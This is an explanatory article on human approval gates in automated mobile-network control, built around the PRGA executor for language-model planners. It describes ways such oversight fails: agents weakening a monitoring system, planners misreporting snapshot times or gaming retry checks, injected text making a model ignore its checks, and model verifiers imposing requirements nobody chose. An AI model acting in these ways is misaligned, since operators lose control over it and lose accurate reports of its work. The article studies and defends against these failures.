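# Human-gate escalation in automated network control

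## What a human gate is

A human gate is a state in an automated decision process in which the software holds a proposed action without carrying it out and waits for a person to decide. Escalation is the step that moves a decision into that state. Human gates exist in power grids, nuclear reactors, process plants and telecom networks. Mobile networks are a good first example because software there already adjusts live equipment, and because *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) describes the mechanism in enough detail to follow a single decision through it. The design is called Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation, or PRGA.

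### A cell that could go to sleep

A mobile network divides its coverage area into cells, each with its own radio equipment. This equipment draws power even when hardly anyone is using it, so a telecom company can save energy at quiet hours by putting a cell into sleep mode and letting neighbouring cells carry the remaining traffic.

In the example that Liu and colleagues use to introduce their design, a planner reads a snapshot showing low load on a cell and proposes putting the cell to sleep. A planner is a program, often an agent built on a large language model, that reads the condition of the network and suggests changes. Its proposal is an intent, a structured message that gives the action, the cell, the time of the snapshot, when the proposal expires, the planner's estimate of the risk, and a procedure for undoing the change. The message contains nothing about the neighbouring cells.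 If they are nearly full, the people still using the sleeping cell will get poor service or none, even though the planner's reading of low load was accurate.

The planner cannot switch anything off. Every intent goes to an executor, the component that checks intents and alone can release them to the network. The executor can look up what the intent leaves out, and it can consult verifiers, which are separate checkers that each vote from one point of view. For a cell sleep PRGA has two of them, one for load and one for the service levels that the company has promised its customers. Behind the software there is an operator, a person on duty. (The industry also uses that word for the company that runs the network; "telecom operator" below means the company.)

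The executor then does one of three things with the intent. It can commit, which authorises the sleep command and sends it towards the radio equipment. It can reject, which blocks the command and returns a machine-readable reason to the planner. Or it can place the intent in the human gate, which keeps the cell awake until the operator decides. A fixed sequence of checks and a rule for counting the verifiers' votes determine which it does.

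Committing or rejecting a request may not be enough when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose the load verifier approves putting a cell to sleep, but the service verifier votes "cannot decide". Committing risks disrupting service for the cell's customers, while rejecting protects them but keeps an idle cell running. Liu and colleagues point out that a refusal also leaves the control objective unresolved, so the planner may send the request again. In their offline test, a scripted planner resubmitted refused intents unchanged, and every case in which the request could never succeed was still open when the test cut it off at 24 submissions. A cap on retries would end that loop without settling whether the cell should sleep. An operator might be able to settle it using information the verifiers lack, such as when a nearby football match will finish.

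There is little evidence that the third outcome improves results. In the same paper's energy-saving simulation, a simpler executor that either allowed an action or left the cell unchanged, without calling on a person, scored 3.86 on a synthetic energy measure, against 3.15 for PRGA. Unsafe actions occurred in about 0.97 percent of decision rounds for both. But the simulation did not model the operator's effort, delay or verdict in escalated cases, so a good decision by a person could not have raised PRGA's score. Two outcomes may be enough for an action as well understood as a cell sleep, and the argument for a gate depends on situations that the simulation leaves out.

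### Where supervisory control sits

AT&T opened a Network Control Center in New York in 1962, which *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes as an early milestone in its history. Staff in the first centres read the state of the network off large status boards and decided when to step in. Software has since taken over much of the monitoring and routine adjustment, and language models now draft changes. Authority to apply those changes has shifted more slowly. In the systems the paper reviews, it still lies with controllers, verification steps and approval procedures outside the language model.

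PRGA works at the supervisory level, where decisions happen every few seconds to minutes. These decisions set which cells sleep, how much power a transmitter uses, and which services get priority. Faster automatic controls work within those settings.

Open RAN formalizes this division. The RAN, or radio access network, is the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio, and Open RAN is an effort to build it from components with published interfaces. ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026) describes control loops at three speeds. Controllers in the radio nodes can work in under 10 milliseconds, for example to schedule transmissions. A near-real-time controller above them runs loops of roughly 10 milliseconds or more. A non-real-time controller, which is part of the network's management software, runs loops of a second or longer, and the decision to put a cell to sleep belongs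 there. For any one use, the slow loop must be much slower than the loops beneath it, or the combination will not be stable.

No operator can approve a scheduling decision in a hundredth of a second, so asking a person is feasible only in the slowest of the three layers. Even there, a person is much slower than the automated executor. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the executor typically settled an intent in about 3 milliseconds from local data, or about 1.8 seconds when it had to fetch evidence, whereas an operator has to open the case, look at the neighbouring cells and reply.

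### Other ways of keeping a person involved

Several arrangements in a control room resemble a human gate. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | What brings the person in | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Each proposal | No action goes ahead |
| Human gate | A proposal that the system cannot settle | That action stays undone; the others proceed |
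| Monitoring with a right to intervene | The person's own judgement | Every action goes ahead |
| Alarm | A measurement that crosses a limit | The condition persists; no action was waiting |
| Emergency stop | The person's decision to halt the system | The system keeps running |

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the two main terms for these arrangements by cause and effect. A human *in the loop* makes a contribution that the process needs to produce any output. A human *on the loop* is outside a process that would produce its output anyway, but can prevent, change or override that output or the process itself. A compulsory sign-off puts the person in the loop, even if signing has become routine.

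A human gate mixes in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight. The operator is in the loop for the cell-sleep intent that the executor has escalated. For intents that the executor commits unaided, the operator is on the loop if they are watching and could step in, and otherwise has no part. The operator can have both roles because Baum and Laux classify a person's contribution separately for each output. The classification is less clear if an unanswered case becomes a refusal after a deadline. The process then reaches an outcome without the operator, whose "yes" begins to look more like an override than a step the process needs.

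Sources differ on what "human in the loop" means. The European Commission's ethics guidelines, as quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, reserve the phrase for the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, which the law firm describes as often impossible and not necessarily desirable. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses it for agents that make most routine decisions themselves and call on people for exceptions and high-risk cases. A supplier who promises a human in the loop may therefore mean that a person signs off on every change or gets a call once a month, so it is worth asking which.

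The most important distinction for a human gate is whether a person approves every action or only the doubtful ones. Zhang and colleagues place these at adjacent levels on a scale of delegated control. At the lower level, the system proposes actions and a person approves each one before it is executed. At the next, the system handles routine work within preset limits and escalates anything unusual, ambiguous or high-risk. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for software agents, separating approval before each consequential action, review afterwards, and escalation on a specific risk signal, such as an irreversible operation or confidence below a set level.

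The usual reason for preferring escalation is that it takes less of operators' time and attention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and says it decays into rubber-stamping as the volume rises. Monitoring keeps the system fast but depends on operators' vigilance, which fades. Using a human gate assumes that an operator who receives few cases will read them properly. One weakness is that an operator who only answers escalations will never see a bad decision to put a cell to sleep if it passed all the checks, whereas an operator who watches everything has at least some chance of noticing it.

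Alarms are older and simpler than human gates. As monitoring software spread through the early control centres, a metric that crossed a threshold could trigger a notification or a preset low-risk action. An alarm reports an existing condition, such as a cell becoming overloaded after its neighbour went to sleep, whereas a human gate applies before the sleep command takes effect. In an emergency stop, a person decides to halt the whole process, which in Baum and Laux's terms is an on-the-loop override of the process itself. At a human gate, the software initiates the pause and holds back only one intent while the network's other decisions continue.

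### The industry's levels of autonomy

Telecom operators measure their automation on a scale from 0 to 5 from TM Forum, an industry association. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) divides network operations into five tasks: execution, awareness, analysis, decision and intent. Here "intent" means the goal the network should serve, not a single proposed action as in PRGA. At Level 0 people do all five tasks. At Level 1 the system shares execution and awareness with them. At Level 2 it handles execution alone and shares awareness and analysis. At Level 3 it also handles awareness alone and shares analysis and decision. At Level 4 it handles the first four tasks alone and shares intent, and at Level 5 it does all five in every scenario. Levels 1 to 4 apply only to selected scenarios, such as fault management in the radio network, so a company can be at different levels in different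 parts of its work. Although the blueprint's table assigns Level 4 decisions entirely to the system, its target for Level 4 fault management keeps manual review for certain automatic repairs. A Level 4 network can therefore contain human gates, and its level alone does not show when a person will have to decide.

### Four design questions

Designers of a human gate have to decide what triggers it and build that trigger in. Most automated systems cannot accurately assess their own limits, according to *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025), the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor. It therefore lists as a myth the common assumption that a system will hand over to a human when a situation becomes unusual. For the sleeping cell, the trigger might be an inconclusive result from a verifier, conflicting results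 from different verifiers, or a gap between the planner's estimate of the risk and the executor's.

They also have to choose a threshold for how much doubt justifies interrupting a person, because a risk score or a verifier's confidence comes in degrees. If the threshold is high, harmful sleeps go through without anyone looking at them, but if it is low, the operator spends the night confirming safe ones.

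That choice depends on how much people can review. The number of cases reaching the operator is the number of intents multiplied by the escalation rate, which is the share of all decisions that the system hands to a person. Adding cells or planners raises the number of intents but not the number of people on shift.

The harm done by waiting for a human's answer depends on the action. A late answer about putting a cell to sleep does little harm, because the cell only wastes some electricity while it stays awake. However, another planner can reconfigure the neighbouring cells during the wait and make the answer out of date, so the executor needs a version check just before release. PRGA's catalogue also includes the command to wake a cell, and delaying that command does harm if morning traffic builds up while it sits in a queue.

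## How a decision reaches the human gate

PRGA's executor handles an intent in two stages. It first checks the intent against data it already holds, which is enough to commit or reject some intents immediately. If doubt remains, it tries to fetch more evidence, including the verifiers' votes, then commits the intent, rejects it or waits for a person.

Liu and colleagues label an intent GATE when it needs more evidence and HUMAN-GATE when it is waiting for a person. Most intents marked GATE never reach a person. In the paper's final test, the executor fetched extra evidence for about 81 percent of intents, but in the energy-saving comparison only 5.0 percent of decision rounds ended with a person. The 5.0 percent reflects an assumption in the simulation, which made each verifier undecided in 5 percent of the cases it did not veto.

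### Checks on local data

The executor runs the first-stage checks in a fixed order and stops at the first one that settles what to do. The limits below are the paper's defaults for energy-saving actions. Liu and colleagues set them by hand before running their tests.

| Step | What must be true of the cell-sleep intent | If it is not true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The message is well formed | Reject |
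| 2 | It expires more than 5 seconds from now | Reject |
| 3 | The planner's snapshot is at most 30 seconds old | Reject |
| 4 | It carries a valid rollback handle | Reject |
| 5 | The executor's own risk score is below 0.80 | Reject |
| 6 | Local data show no breach of a service limit | Reject |
| 7 | The planner's risk estimate is within 0.15 of the executor's | Fetch evidence |
| 8 | The planner has not asked for more evidence | Fetch evidence |
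| 9 | No other active intent conflicts with it | Fetch evidence |
| 10 | Local data are enough to judge every service limit | Fetch evidence |
| 11 | The risk score is at most 0.30 and no precondition is outstanding | Fetch evidence |

An intent that passes all eleven steps can commit without a vote. Because the executor checks the steps in order, it can reject a suspicious request before reaching the step that would send it to a person. For example, if the snapshot is 40 seconds old and the planner's risk estimate is far from the executor's, the executor rejects the intent at step 3 because of the snapshot's age and never compares the risk estimates.

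The rollback handle in step 4 refers to a procedure for undoing the action, in this case waking the cell. The executor checks that the procedure exists, covers equipment it can reach, matches the policy version under which the planner issued the intent, and has neither expired nor been used. It does not check that waking the cell would work, and the simulations tested only whether a handle was present. Actions that the catalogue classes as irreversible skip this step. Their irreversibility does not send them to a person either, although Zhou and colleagues list irreversible operations among the usual escalation triggers.

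For step 5 the executor adds up four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

risk = 0.3 × (risk class) + 0.3 × (age of snapshot) + 0.2 × (conflict) + 0.2 × (resource use)

The risk class is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 for actions of low, medium or high risk, and a cell sleep counts as medium. The age term is the snapshot's age divided by the 30-second limit. Suppose the snapshot is 10 seconds old, nothing conflicts with the sleep, and the equipment concerned is running at 20 percent of capacity. The score is then 0.15 + 0.10 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.29, just low enough to commit at step 11. If the same intent arrives five seconds later, when the snapshot is 15 seconds old, it scores 0.34 and the executor looks for more evidence. A separate, calibrated estimate of the probability of harm must also fall within a set limit before anything commits.

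In the sleeping-cell example, step 10 may decide the outcome before the score does. The executor has to judge whether the neighbouring cells can take over the traffic. If its local data show that they cannot, it rejects the sleep at step 6. If the data are inconclusive, a low score is not enough to get the intent through, and the executor needs evidence from elsewhere.

### Fetching evidence and counting votes

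Before requesting evidence, the executor estimates whether there is enough time for it to arrive and go through verification before the intent expires. The executor also requires a minimum connection speed, which is 2 KiB per second by default for energy-saving actions. If both conditions hold, it requests a summary of the relevant constraints, a list of possibly conflicting intents, a note of missing information, and the votes of the load and service verifiers.

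The cell can go to sleep if every verifier approves, no precondition is outstanding, and a fresh estimate of the harm is within its limit. A single veto rejects the intent. If no verifier vetoes but at least one cannot decide, the executor places the intent in the human gate. It does the same if the response arrives on time but contains no votes. If the response arrives too late or the fetch fails, the executor rejects the intent.

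When the executor cannot fetch any evidence, it decides without calling a person. It rejects any intent that entered the second stage through steps 7 to 10. It can still commit an intent that only step 11 held back, using local data, if the action is reversible, no precondition is outstanding, the risk score is at most 0.50, and the estimated probability of harm meets a stricter limit. The cell sleep that scored 0.34 could therefore go ahead during a fault in the link that carries the evidence, without the operator being notified.

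That is a choice, since the mathematical model in the same paper allows the executor to select the human gate before fetching anything, but the published algorithms never use this option. One rival design in the simulation, which Liu and colleagues based on CAIF, a system that checks requests against a formal contract, sends a round to a person when information is missing or too few verifiers approve. It escalated 8.1 percent of energy-saving rounds, compared with 5.0 percent for PRGA, though the two designs also differ in other ways.

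PRGA also has five rules that Liu and colleagues call invariants, which apply to every intent:

- An intent whose snapshot was too old on arrival never commits.
- An action that can be undone never commits without a valid rollback handle.
- An intent that enters the second stage through steps 7 to 10 commits only after evidence has arrived and the verifiers have approved it.
- The executor writes the full audit record after the decision, and the record cannot change the outcome.
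- An approval lapses if a version check just before release finds that the network has changed.

The fourth rule prevents record-keeping from affecting the decision, and the other four limit what the executor may release. None of them ensures that a difficult case reaches a person.

### Why doubtful cases end in refusal

It makes sense to refuse an intent based on stale data rather than escalate it, because an operator given a 40-second-old snapshot could only ask for a new one. The planner can fetch that itself if the rejection identifies the problem. Every rejection in PRGA therefore includes a receipt that gives a reason code, the conditions the intent violated, and whether and when the planner may try again. The receipt also suggests the smallest change that might succeed and, for a numerical setting such as transmitter power, the range that would pass.

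The same reasoning covers a missing rollback handle, which the planner can add. An operator who approved the sleep without one would be accepting a change with no prepared way to undo it. When evidence is late, the intent is close to expiry by the time the executor gives up, and a person would take longer to answer than the verifiers did.

Letting vetoes stand without human review is harder to defend. A verifier vetoes an action when it finds a problem, such as neighbouring cells with no room for a sleeping cell's traffic. If operators could routinely overrule vetoes, an operator under pressure to save energy might overrule correct ones. But a verifier can be wrong. A load verifier that reads a faulty traffic counter might veto every cell sleep in a district, and each veto would look like a valid safety decision. The company would pay for the extra electricity, and the votes alone would never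 alert an operator to the fault.

The other reason to refuse a stale snapshot is to spare the operator. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, but Anthropic takes the figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex. Sending every stale snapshot to a network operator would encourage the same habit.

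These arguments work best when doing nothing is safe, which is true when the command is to put a cell to sleep but not always when it is to wake one. PRGA's routing accounts for an action's risk class and whether it can be undone, but not for the harm of inaction, so it refuses a wake command based on a stale snapshot just as it would a sleep command. A designer could reasonably escalate only the refused wake command.

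### Retries and the circuit breaker

A refused planner may try again. Zhou and colleagues note that software agents in general can loop indefinitely or run up costs unless something outside the model limits them, which is why production systems cap steps, spending and time. PRGA limits retries by treating an intent and all its resubmissions as one parent transaction with a shared retry budget, K. The default is K = 3, which allows at most K + 1 = 4 evaluations, including the original.

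A resubmission gets an evaluation only if it shows progress. It must pass at least one of five tests:

- The set of violated conditions has shrunk.
- The planner has repaired a field that the receipt named, such as the rollback handle.
- A numerical setting has moved into the range that the receipt gave.
- The network resource has changed version since the refusal.
- The scheduled retry time has passed, and the reservation that blocked the action has changed.

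A resubmission that fails all five does not use up an evaluation. A second failure in a row trips what the paper calls a circuit breaker, and the executor sends the case to the human gate. An intent can otherwise reach a person only through an undecided or empty vote.

The process must end as long as the planner keeps answering and the executor enforces a time limit on each evaluation. In the longest case with K = 3, the planner makes one useless resubmission before each of its three evaluated retries and another after the last. Its next attempt either trips the breaker or comes after the budget is spent, which brings a final rejection. That makes nine submissions, of which the executor evaluates four.

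Whether a refused intent reaches the operator depends partly on how the planner behaves. If the planner stops after one refusal, the operator is not called. If it repeats itself twice, the operator gets the case. If it keeps making repairs that count as progress but never succeeds, the budget runs out and the case closes without reaching the operator.

Liu and colleagues tested the retry rules offline with 720 parent transactions in each of three groups. The planner could fix the requests in the first group, those in the second could succeed only after conditions changed, and those in the third could never succeed. Three scripted planners handled the same requests under the same cap of 24 submissions. One resent each refused intent unchanged, one made repairs from the receipts with no further limit on retries, and one made repairs under PRGA's limits.

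| Requests | Planner | Safely committed | Still open at the cap | Most evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairable | Resends unchanged | 0% | 100% | 24 |
| Repairable | Repairs, no limits | 100% | 0% | 3 |
| Repairable | Repairs, PRGA limits | 100% | 0% | 3 |
| Temporarily infeasible | Resends unchanged | 100% | 0% | 16 |
| Temporarily infeasible | Repairs, no limits | 100% | 0% | 2 |
| Temporarily infeasible | Repairs, PRGA limits | 100% | 0% | 2 |
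| Permanently infeasible | Resends unchanged | 0% | 100% | 24 |
| Permanently infeasible | Repairs, no limits | 0% | 50% | 24 |
| Permanently infeasible | Repairs, PRGA limits | 0% | 0% | 2 |

The successful commits were mostly due to the receipts, because the planner that used them without any limits did just as well on the first two groups. That planner was also faster on repairable requests, with a median of about 498 milliseconds against 698 for PRGA, because PRGA makes a planner wait between attempts. The limits made a difference for requests that could never succeed. PRGA closed all 720 of these within two evaluations, half with a final rejection and half by calling a person. Reducing the budget K from 3 to 1 left 47 of the 720 repairable requests uncommitted, while raising it to 5 changed nothing.

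In all 360 cases that reached a person, a verifier had vetoed the request and no permitted setting could fix it. An operator has little reason to approve such requests and would do better to find out why the planner keeps making them, and perhaps change its goal or check the verifier. After an undecided vote, the operator instead has to decide whether the cell should sleep now, so the operator's screen should show whether a case came from a veto or an undecided vote.

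Scripted planners are easier to contain than language-model planners. They either repeat the same request or follow the receipt, whereas a language model might make small changes that pass a progress test without addressing the problem. Liu and colleagues did not test language-model planners that repair their own requests, leaving that to future work.

Claude Code has a similar rule in everyday use. In its automatic mode, a classifier blocks commands it judges risky, and the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. This rule is simpler than PRGA's breaker because it counts blocks whether or not the agent has changed its approach. It is also broader because it changes how the program treats later commands, whereas PRGA's breaker hands over only the stuck transaction.

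### Keeping the gate out of the planner's reach

All of this assumes that the planner cannot release an intent itself. If the checks were only instructions in a language model's prompt, the model could misread them, or text from a log file or trouble ticket could cause it to ignore them. This separation is the central boundary in Zhang and colleagues' reference design for networks that use language models. It divides the *proposal artifact*, an output such as a draft configuration that others can inspect, from *commit authority*, the power to approve that proposal for the live network. Approval is followed by *governed execution*, in which existing control systems apply the change, in stages where appropriate, monitor the result and reverse the change if necessary. A proposal that fails a check goes back to the proposing side with an explanation, much like a PRGA rejection.

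Their main argument is that a model's skill at proposing changes is poor evidence that it is fit to commit them. A configuration can have correct syntax and still break company policy, and a routing change can meet its local goal while harming a service elsewhere. A better language model may write more convincing proposals without having any more information about those effects. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends a similar division of work because one wrong change can spread quickly through a network and cause widespread damage. The model gathers evidence and drafts small changes, but is rarely the right component to decide what is true about the network.

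*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) formalises this idea. The model may propose only actions from a finite list. A fixed function outside the model takes the action, its parameters and the context, such as the requester's identity, and returns "allow" or "deny". If the function is correct and every action must pass through it, no model output can cause a forbidden action to run. The guarantee covers only authorisation, so the model can still propose bad actions, and any that the rules allow will run. PRGA's executor follows the same principle but adds a third result for cases its rules cannot settle.

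Two conditions for such a boundary are easy to overlook: agents must not be able to bypass it or edit their own safeguards. PRGA's guarantees depend on every command from its planners going through the executor, so they would no longer hold if a planner also had a password for the radio equipment. As an example of agents editing safeguards, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during coding tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

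The other condition, that the gate needs facts that do not come from the planner, is only partly met by PRGA. The executor calculates its own risk score but takes the snapshot's time from the planner's message. A planner that gave the wrong time could get old data past step 3 and also lower the risk score. Liu and colleagues assume that no planner acts maliciously, but a planner could still give the wrong time by mistake. Having the monitoring system timestamp and sign each snapshot would prevent this.

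### A gate that depends on prior verification

PRGA evaluates each action given current conditions. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) instead proposes a gate that depends mainly on how thoroughly someone has checked the *skill* behind the request. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that a language-model agent loads to perform a task. Metere treats every skill as untrusted code, even if it has a valid signature, because a signature shows who endorsed the package, not how it behaves.

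Each skill has one of four verification levels. At the lowest, *unverified*, every irreversible action goes to the gate for approval. At *declared*, a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouched for a list of actions it may take. The system then approves irreversible actions on the list automatically and may send the rest to the gate. A *tested* skill has also passed trials with agents that attempt destructive actions, and the system checks its record during each session and ends the session if something does not match. The highest level, *formal*, requires a machine-checked proof that the skill stays within its list. Metere describes this level as aspirational, and it does not change when actions go to the gate.

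An irreversible action passes through four steps: request, decision, execution and audit. A component called a broker makes the decision. The broker can be a written policy, a remote service or a person, and a person who does not answer in time is treated as refusing. The trust levels are fixed before the agent starts, and the agent cannot raise them. Metere prefers four distinct levels to a continuous trust score because an agent might argue its way to a higher score. The gate must also have no off switch, so that an operator in a hurry cannot disable it.

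The levels are meant to prevent rubber-stamping by having the careful verification done once, before the system runs, so that people have fewer questions to answer at the gate. Metere does not measure how many questions this saves or how well people answer the rest. The main experiment tests whether the audit log matches what happened. In 27,000 simulated runs, with a program approving every request, the check caught every planted fault, including actions that bypassed the gate, and raised no false alarms. The check compares only the type of action and its target. In a network, it would detect an approved sleep command that reached the wrong cell, but it would miss a power reduction larger than the operator approved.

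PRGA classes a cell sleep as reversible because the cell can wake again. Metere calls an action reversible only if the system can restore the earlier state without outside help, and waking the cell does not restore a call that dropped when the cell went to sleep. Under this stricter definition, an unverified planner would need approval for every cell sleep, while a planner with cell sleep on its declared list would need none, even on a night when the neighbouring cells were full. Prior verification cannot detect that the neighbours are full, and PRGA's checks of current conditions cannot establish that the planner's code is sound, so an operator that takes planners from outside suppliers has reason to use both.

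## Disagreement between verifiers as the trigger

Liu and colleagues' voting rule for PRGA commits an intent only if every vote received is an approval. Any veto rejects the intent, and any other result, including no votes at all, sends it to the human gate.

PRGA has load and service verifiers for energy saving, and two more that protect slices, which are shares of the network that the company reserves for particular services. A slice isolation verifier vetoes any change that would leave a slice below its guaranteed minimum, and a fairness verifier vetoes changes that would divide capacity too unevenly. The fairness verifier measures evenness with Jain's index, which is 1 when everyone gets the same share and 1/n when one of n users gets everything.

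A case goes to the operator when a verifier cannot decide, so "disagreement" is a loose name for this trigger. If the load verifier approves a cell sleep and the service verifier vetoes it, the executor rejects the intent without calling anyone. The operator does get the case if both verifiers cannot decide, even though their results agree.

A designer has to decide when a verifier should abstain. A PRGA verifier can approve only if it predicts that a service limit will hold with a safety margin. If it predicts that the limit will hold, but by less than that margin, the designer could have it veto or abstain. The operator would be alerted to the case only if it abstained.

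### What happens with more verifiers

Liu and colleagues simulated the votes in their tests instead of running working verifiers. Each simulated verifier vetoes with probability

0.05 + 0.3r + 0.2λ

where r is the planner's risk estimate and λ is the current load, both between 0 and 1. A verifier that does not veto has a 5 percent chance of being undecided and otherwise approves.

Take an intent with r = 0.4 and λ = 0.5. Each verifier has a 27 percent chance of vetoing it and a 0.73 × 0.95 = 69 percent chance of approving it. Two verifiers both approve 48 percent of the time. At least one vetoes 47 percent of the time, which leaves 5 percent for the operator. The same calculation for other numbers of verifiers gives:

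| Verifiers | Commit | Reject | Human gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 27% | 4% |
| 2 | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| 3 | 33% | 61% | 6% |
| 4 | 23% | 72% | 5% |

Adding verifiers mostly increases refusals. Each new verifier may cast an undecided vote, but it may also cast a veto, which overrides any undecided votes. With more than three verifiers, the share of cases sent to the operator starts to shrink, so adding more reduces human oversight.

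These figures follow from the formula and could be quite different with real verifiers. The formula also doesn't account for whether an intent is actually dangerous, so at the same risk estimate and load, a simulated verifier is as likely to veto a safe intent as a dangerous one. The simulation therefore cannot show whether split votes identify dangerous intents.

### Other ways to count votes

Other rules would treat the same votes very differently. With three verifiers and the same r and λ:

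| Rule | Commit | Reject | Human gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRGA: all approve to commit, any veto rejects | 33% | 61% | 6% |
| Majority: two approvals commit, two vetoes reject | 78% | 18% | 4% |
| All approve or all veto; anything else goes to a person | 33% | 2% | 65% |
| All approve to commit; anything else goes to a person | 33% | 0% | 67% |

Majority voting suits checkers that all check the same thing, such as three sensors measuring one pressure in a process plant, where two can outvote a faulty third. PRGA's verifiers check different things, so they can disagree and both be correct. For example, putting a cell to sleep might break a promise to a customer even if the neighbouring cells have room, so the load verifier's approval should not count against the service verifier's veto.

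Majority voting is one case of a k-of-n rule, which requires k of n verifiers to agree. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses such a rule in content moderation, where five language-model agents judge each post and the system checks whether at least four agree. It also measures how similar the agents' written reasons are, since agents can reach the same verdict for unrelated reasons. The CAIF-based design in the PRGA simulation adds a veto to a k-of-n rule, so one veto rejects an intent no matter how many verifiers approve it.

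Another option is an arbiter who decides only the cases on which others disagree. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers give different answers to a question and discuss them, and then a person or a trusted model judges. The advisers may talk each other into the wrong answer, which the paper calls an agreement trap. Since the protocol starts only when the advisers disagree, the arbiter never sees a question on which both began with the same wrong answer.

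Some older systems go straight to a safe state when their programs disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes railway control around Gothenburg, where two separately written programs computed the signals and any difference between their outputs turned the lights red. On the Airbus A310, a lasting difference between the outputs of two programs disconnected the automatic control of the slats and flaps, and the crew had backup procedures for landing without it. PRGA's veto works much the same way when the cell is awake and can stay awake.

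### Whether one veto should be final

The strongest practical reason to let one veto decide is the operator's workload. In the three-verifier example, sending every veto to a person would raise the escalation rate from 6 to 67 percent. A vetoed planner may also be able to use its receipt to submit a safer request and still reach its goal.

A veto can also stop a confident mistake. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), agents searched for mathematical proofs, and verifiers built on different language models checked their attempts. On three of twelve occasions, the verifier using Google's Gemini approved a supposed solution to an open problem, but the one using OpenAI's GPT rejected it. A system with only the Gemini verifier would have announced a solution each time. These cases support having a second verifier more than they support the veto itself, because any rule requiring more than one approval would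 have stopped the announcements.

Requiring every verifier to approve a proposal also causes some good proposals to fail. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested a rule that passed a proof only if three model judges all passed it. On 1,000 proofs, the rule passed 45 that a human grader failed and failed 76 that the grader passed. Some of those 76 may have deserved to fail, because a stronger model that reviewed 15 of them agreed with the judges on 8.

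One overly strict verifier can cause many such refusals. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that language models checking work against a list of requirements sometimes added requirements of their own. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as compulsory. If a verifier like that had a veto, the company would end up enforcing requirements that nobody had chosen.

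Language-model verifiers pose a further problem for PRGA, because its human gate depends on verifiers abstaining when they cannot decide. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models to judge what an automated verifier can check. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but contradicted each other on borderline ones, with some leaning consistently towards yes and others towards no. The instructions did not let them hedge, so they might have abstained if allowed to. But if PRGA's verifiers behaved this way, a borderline intent would get one approval and one veto, and the executor would reject it without referring it to the operator, even though the gate is meant to catch such cases.

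A sensible compromise would depend on the reason for the veto. An operator has little to add if the load verifier has calculated that the neighbouring cells lack capacity, but might well have something to add if one language model has judged the action unwise from the evidence and another disagrees. PRGA treats both kinds of veto alike. Even a narrow exception can lead to frequent escalation. Three of the simulated rivals passed only one type of refused action to a person, but still did so in 15.1 percent of slice-protection rounds.

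### When the planner and executor disagree about risk

PRGA also checks for disagreement before any verifier votes, and requires more evidence if the planner's and executor's risk estimates differ by more than 0.15.

The executor scored the risk of the cell sleep at 0.29, which is low enough to commit on local data. If the planner put the risk at 0.10, the gap of 0.19 would force the executor to fetch evidence. A planner estimate of 0.50 would do the same, because the check uses only the size of the gap. The verifiers then arbitrate between the planner and the executor.

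A large gap between the two risk scores may mean that one score reflects something the other omits, such as a reservation on a neighbouring cell, or only that they use different scales. The executor's score is a weighted sum of four quantities, whereas a language-model planner's score may be a guess. A planner that always guessed 0.2 too low would trigger a fetch for every intent. In their experiments with limited evidence budgets, Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance of 0.15 with the 95th percentile of the gaps observed when planners declared risk honestly, so the gap should exceed the tolerance for about one honest declaration in twenty.

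A small gap between the planner's and executor's risk estimates is only weak evidence that they are accurate. Both can rest on the same bad measurement, and a planner with access to the executor's formula could match its score every time. The simulated votes have a related weakness, because each verifier's chance of vetoing depends on the planner's estimate. Understating the risk by 0.15 would lower that chance by 4.5 percentage points and could still go undetected by the check. Real verifiers should assess the risk without seeing the planner's estimate.

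### Verifiers that make the same mistakes

Suppose that two verifiers each miss 10 percent of unsafe intents. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. But if the second verifier misses 60 percent of the intents that the first one misses, both miss 6 percent. For every 1,000 unsafe intents:

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both verifiers notice the danger | 810 | 860 |
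| Only one notices | 180 | 80 |
| Neither notices | 10 | 60 |

When the verifiers make the same mistakes, they disagree about 80 of the unsafe intents instead of 180. A manager who watched only the disagreement rate would think the verifiers had improved, but six times as many unsafe intents would pass with unanimous approval.

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, some hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and taking the majority answer. The calculations behind this approach assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, who wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing them. Each program had to decide from radar data whether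 to launch an interceptor missile.

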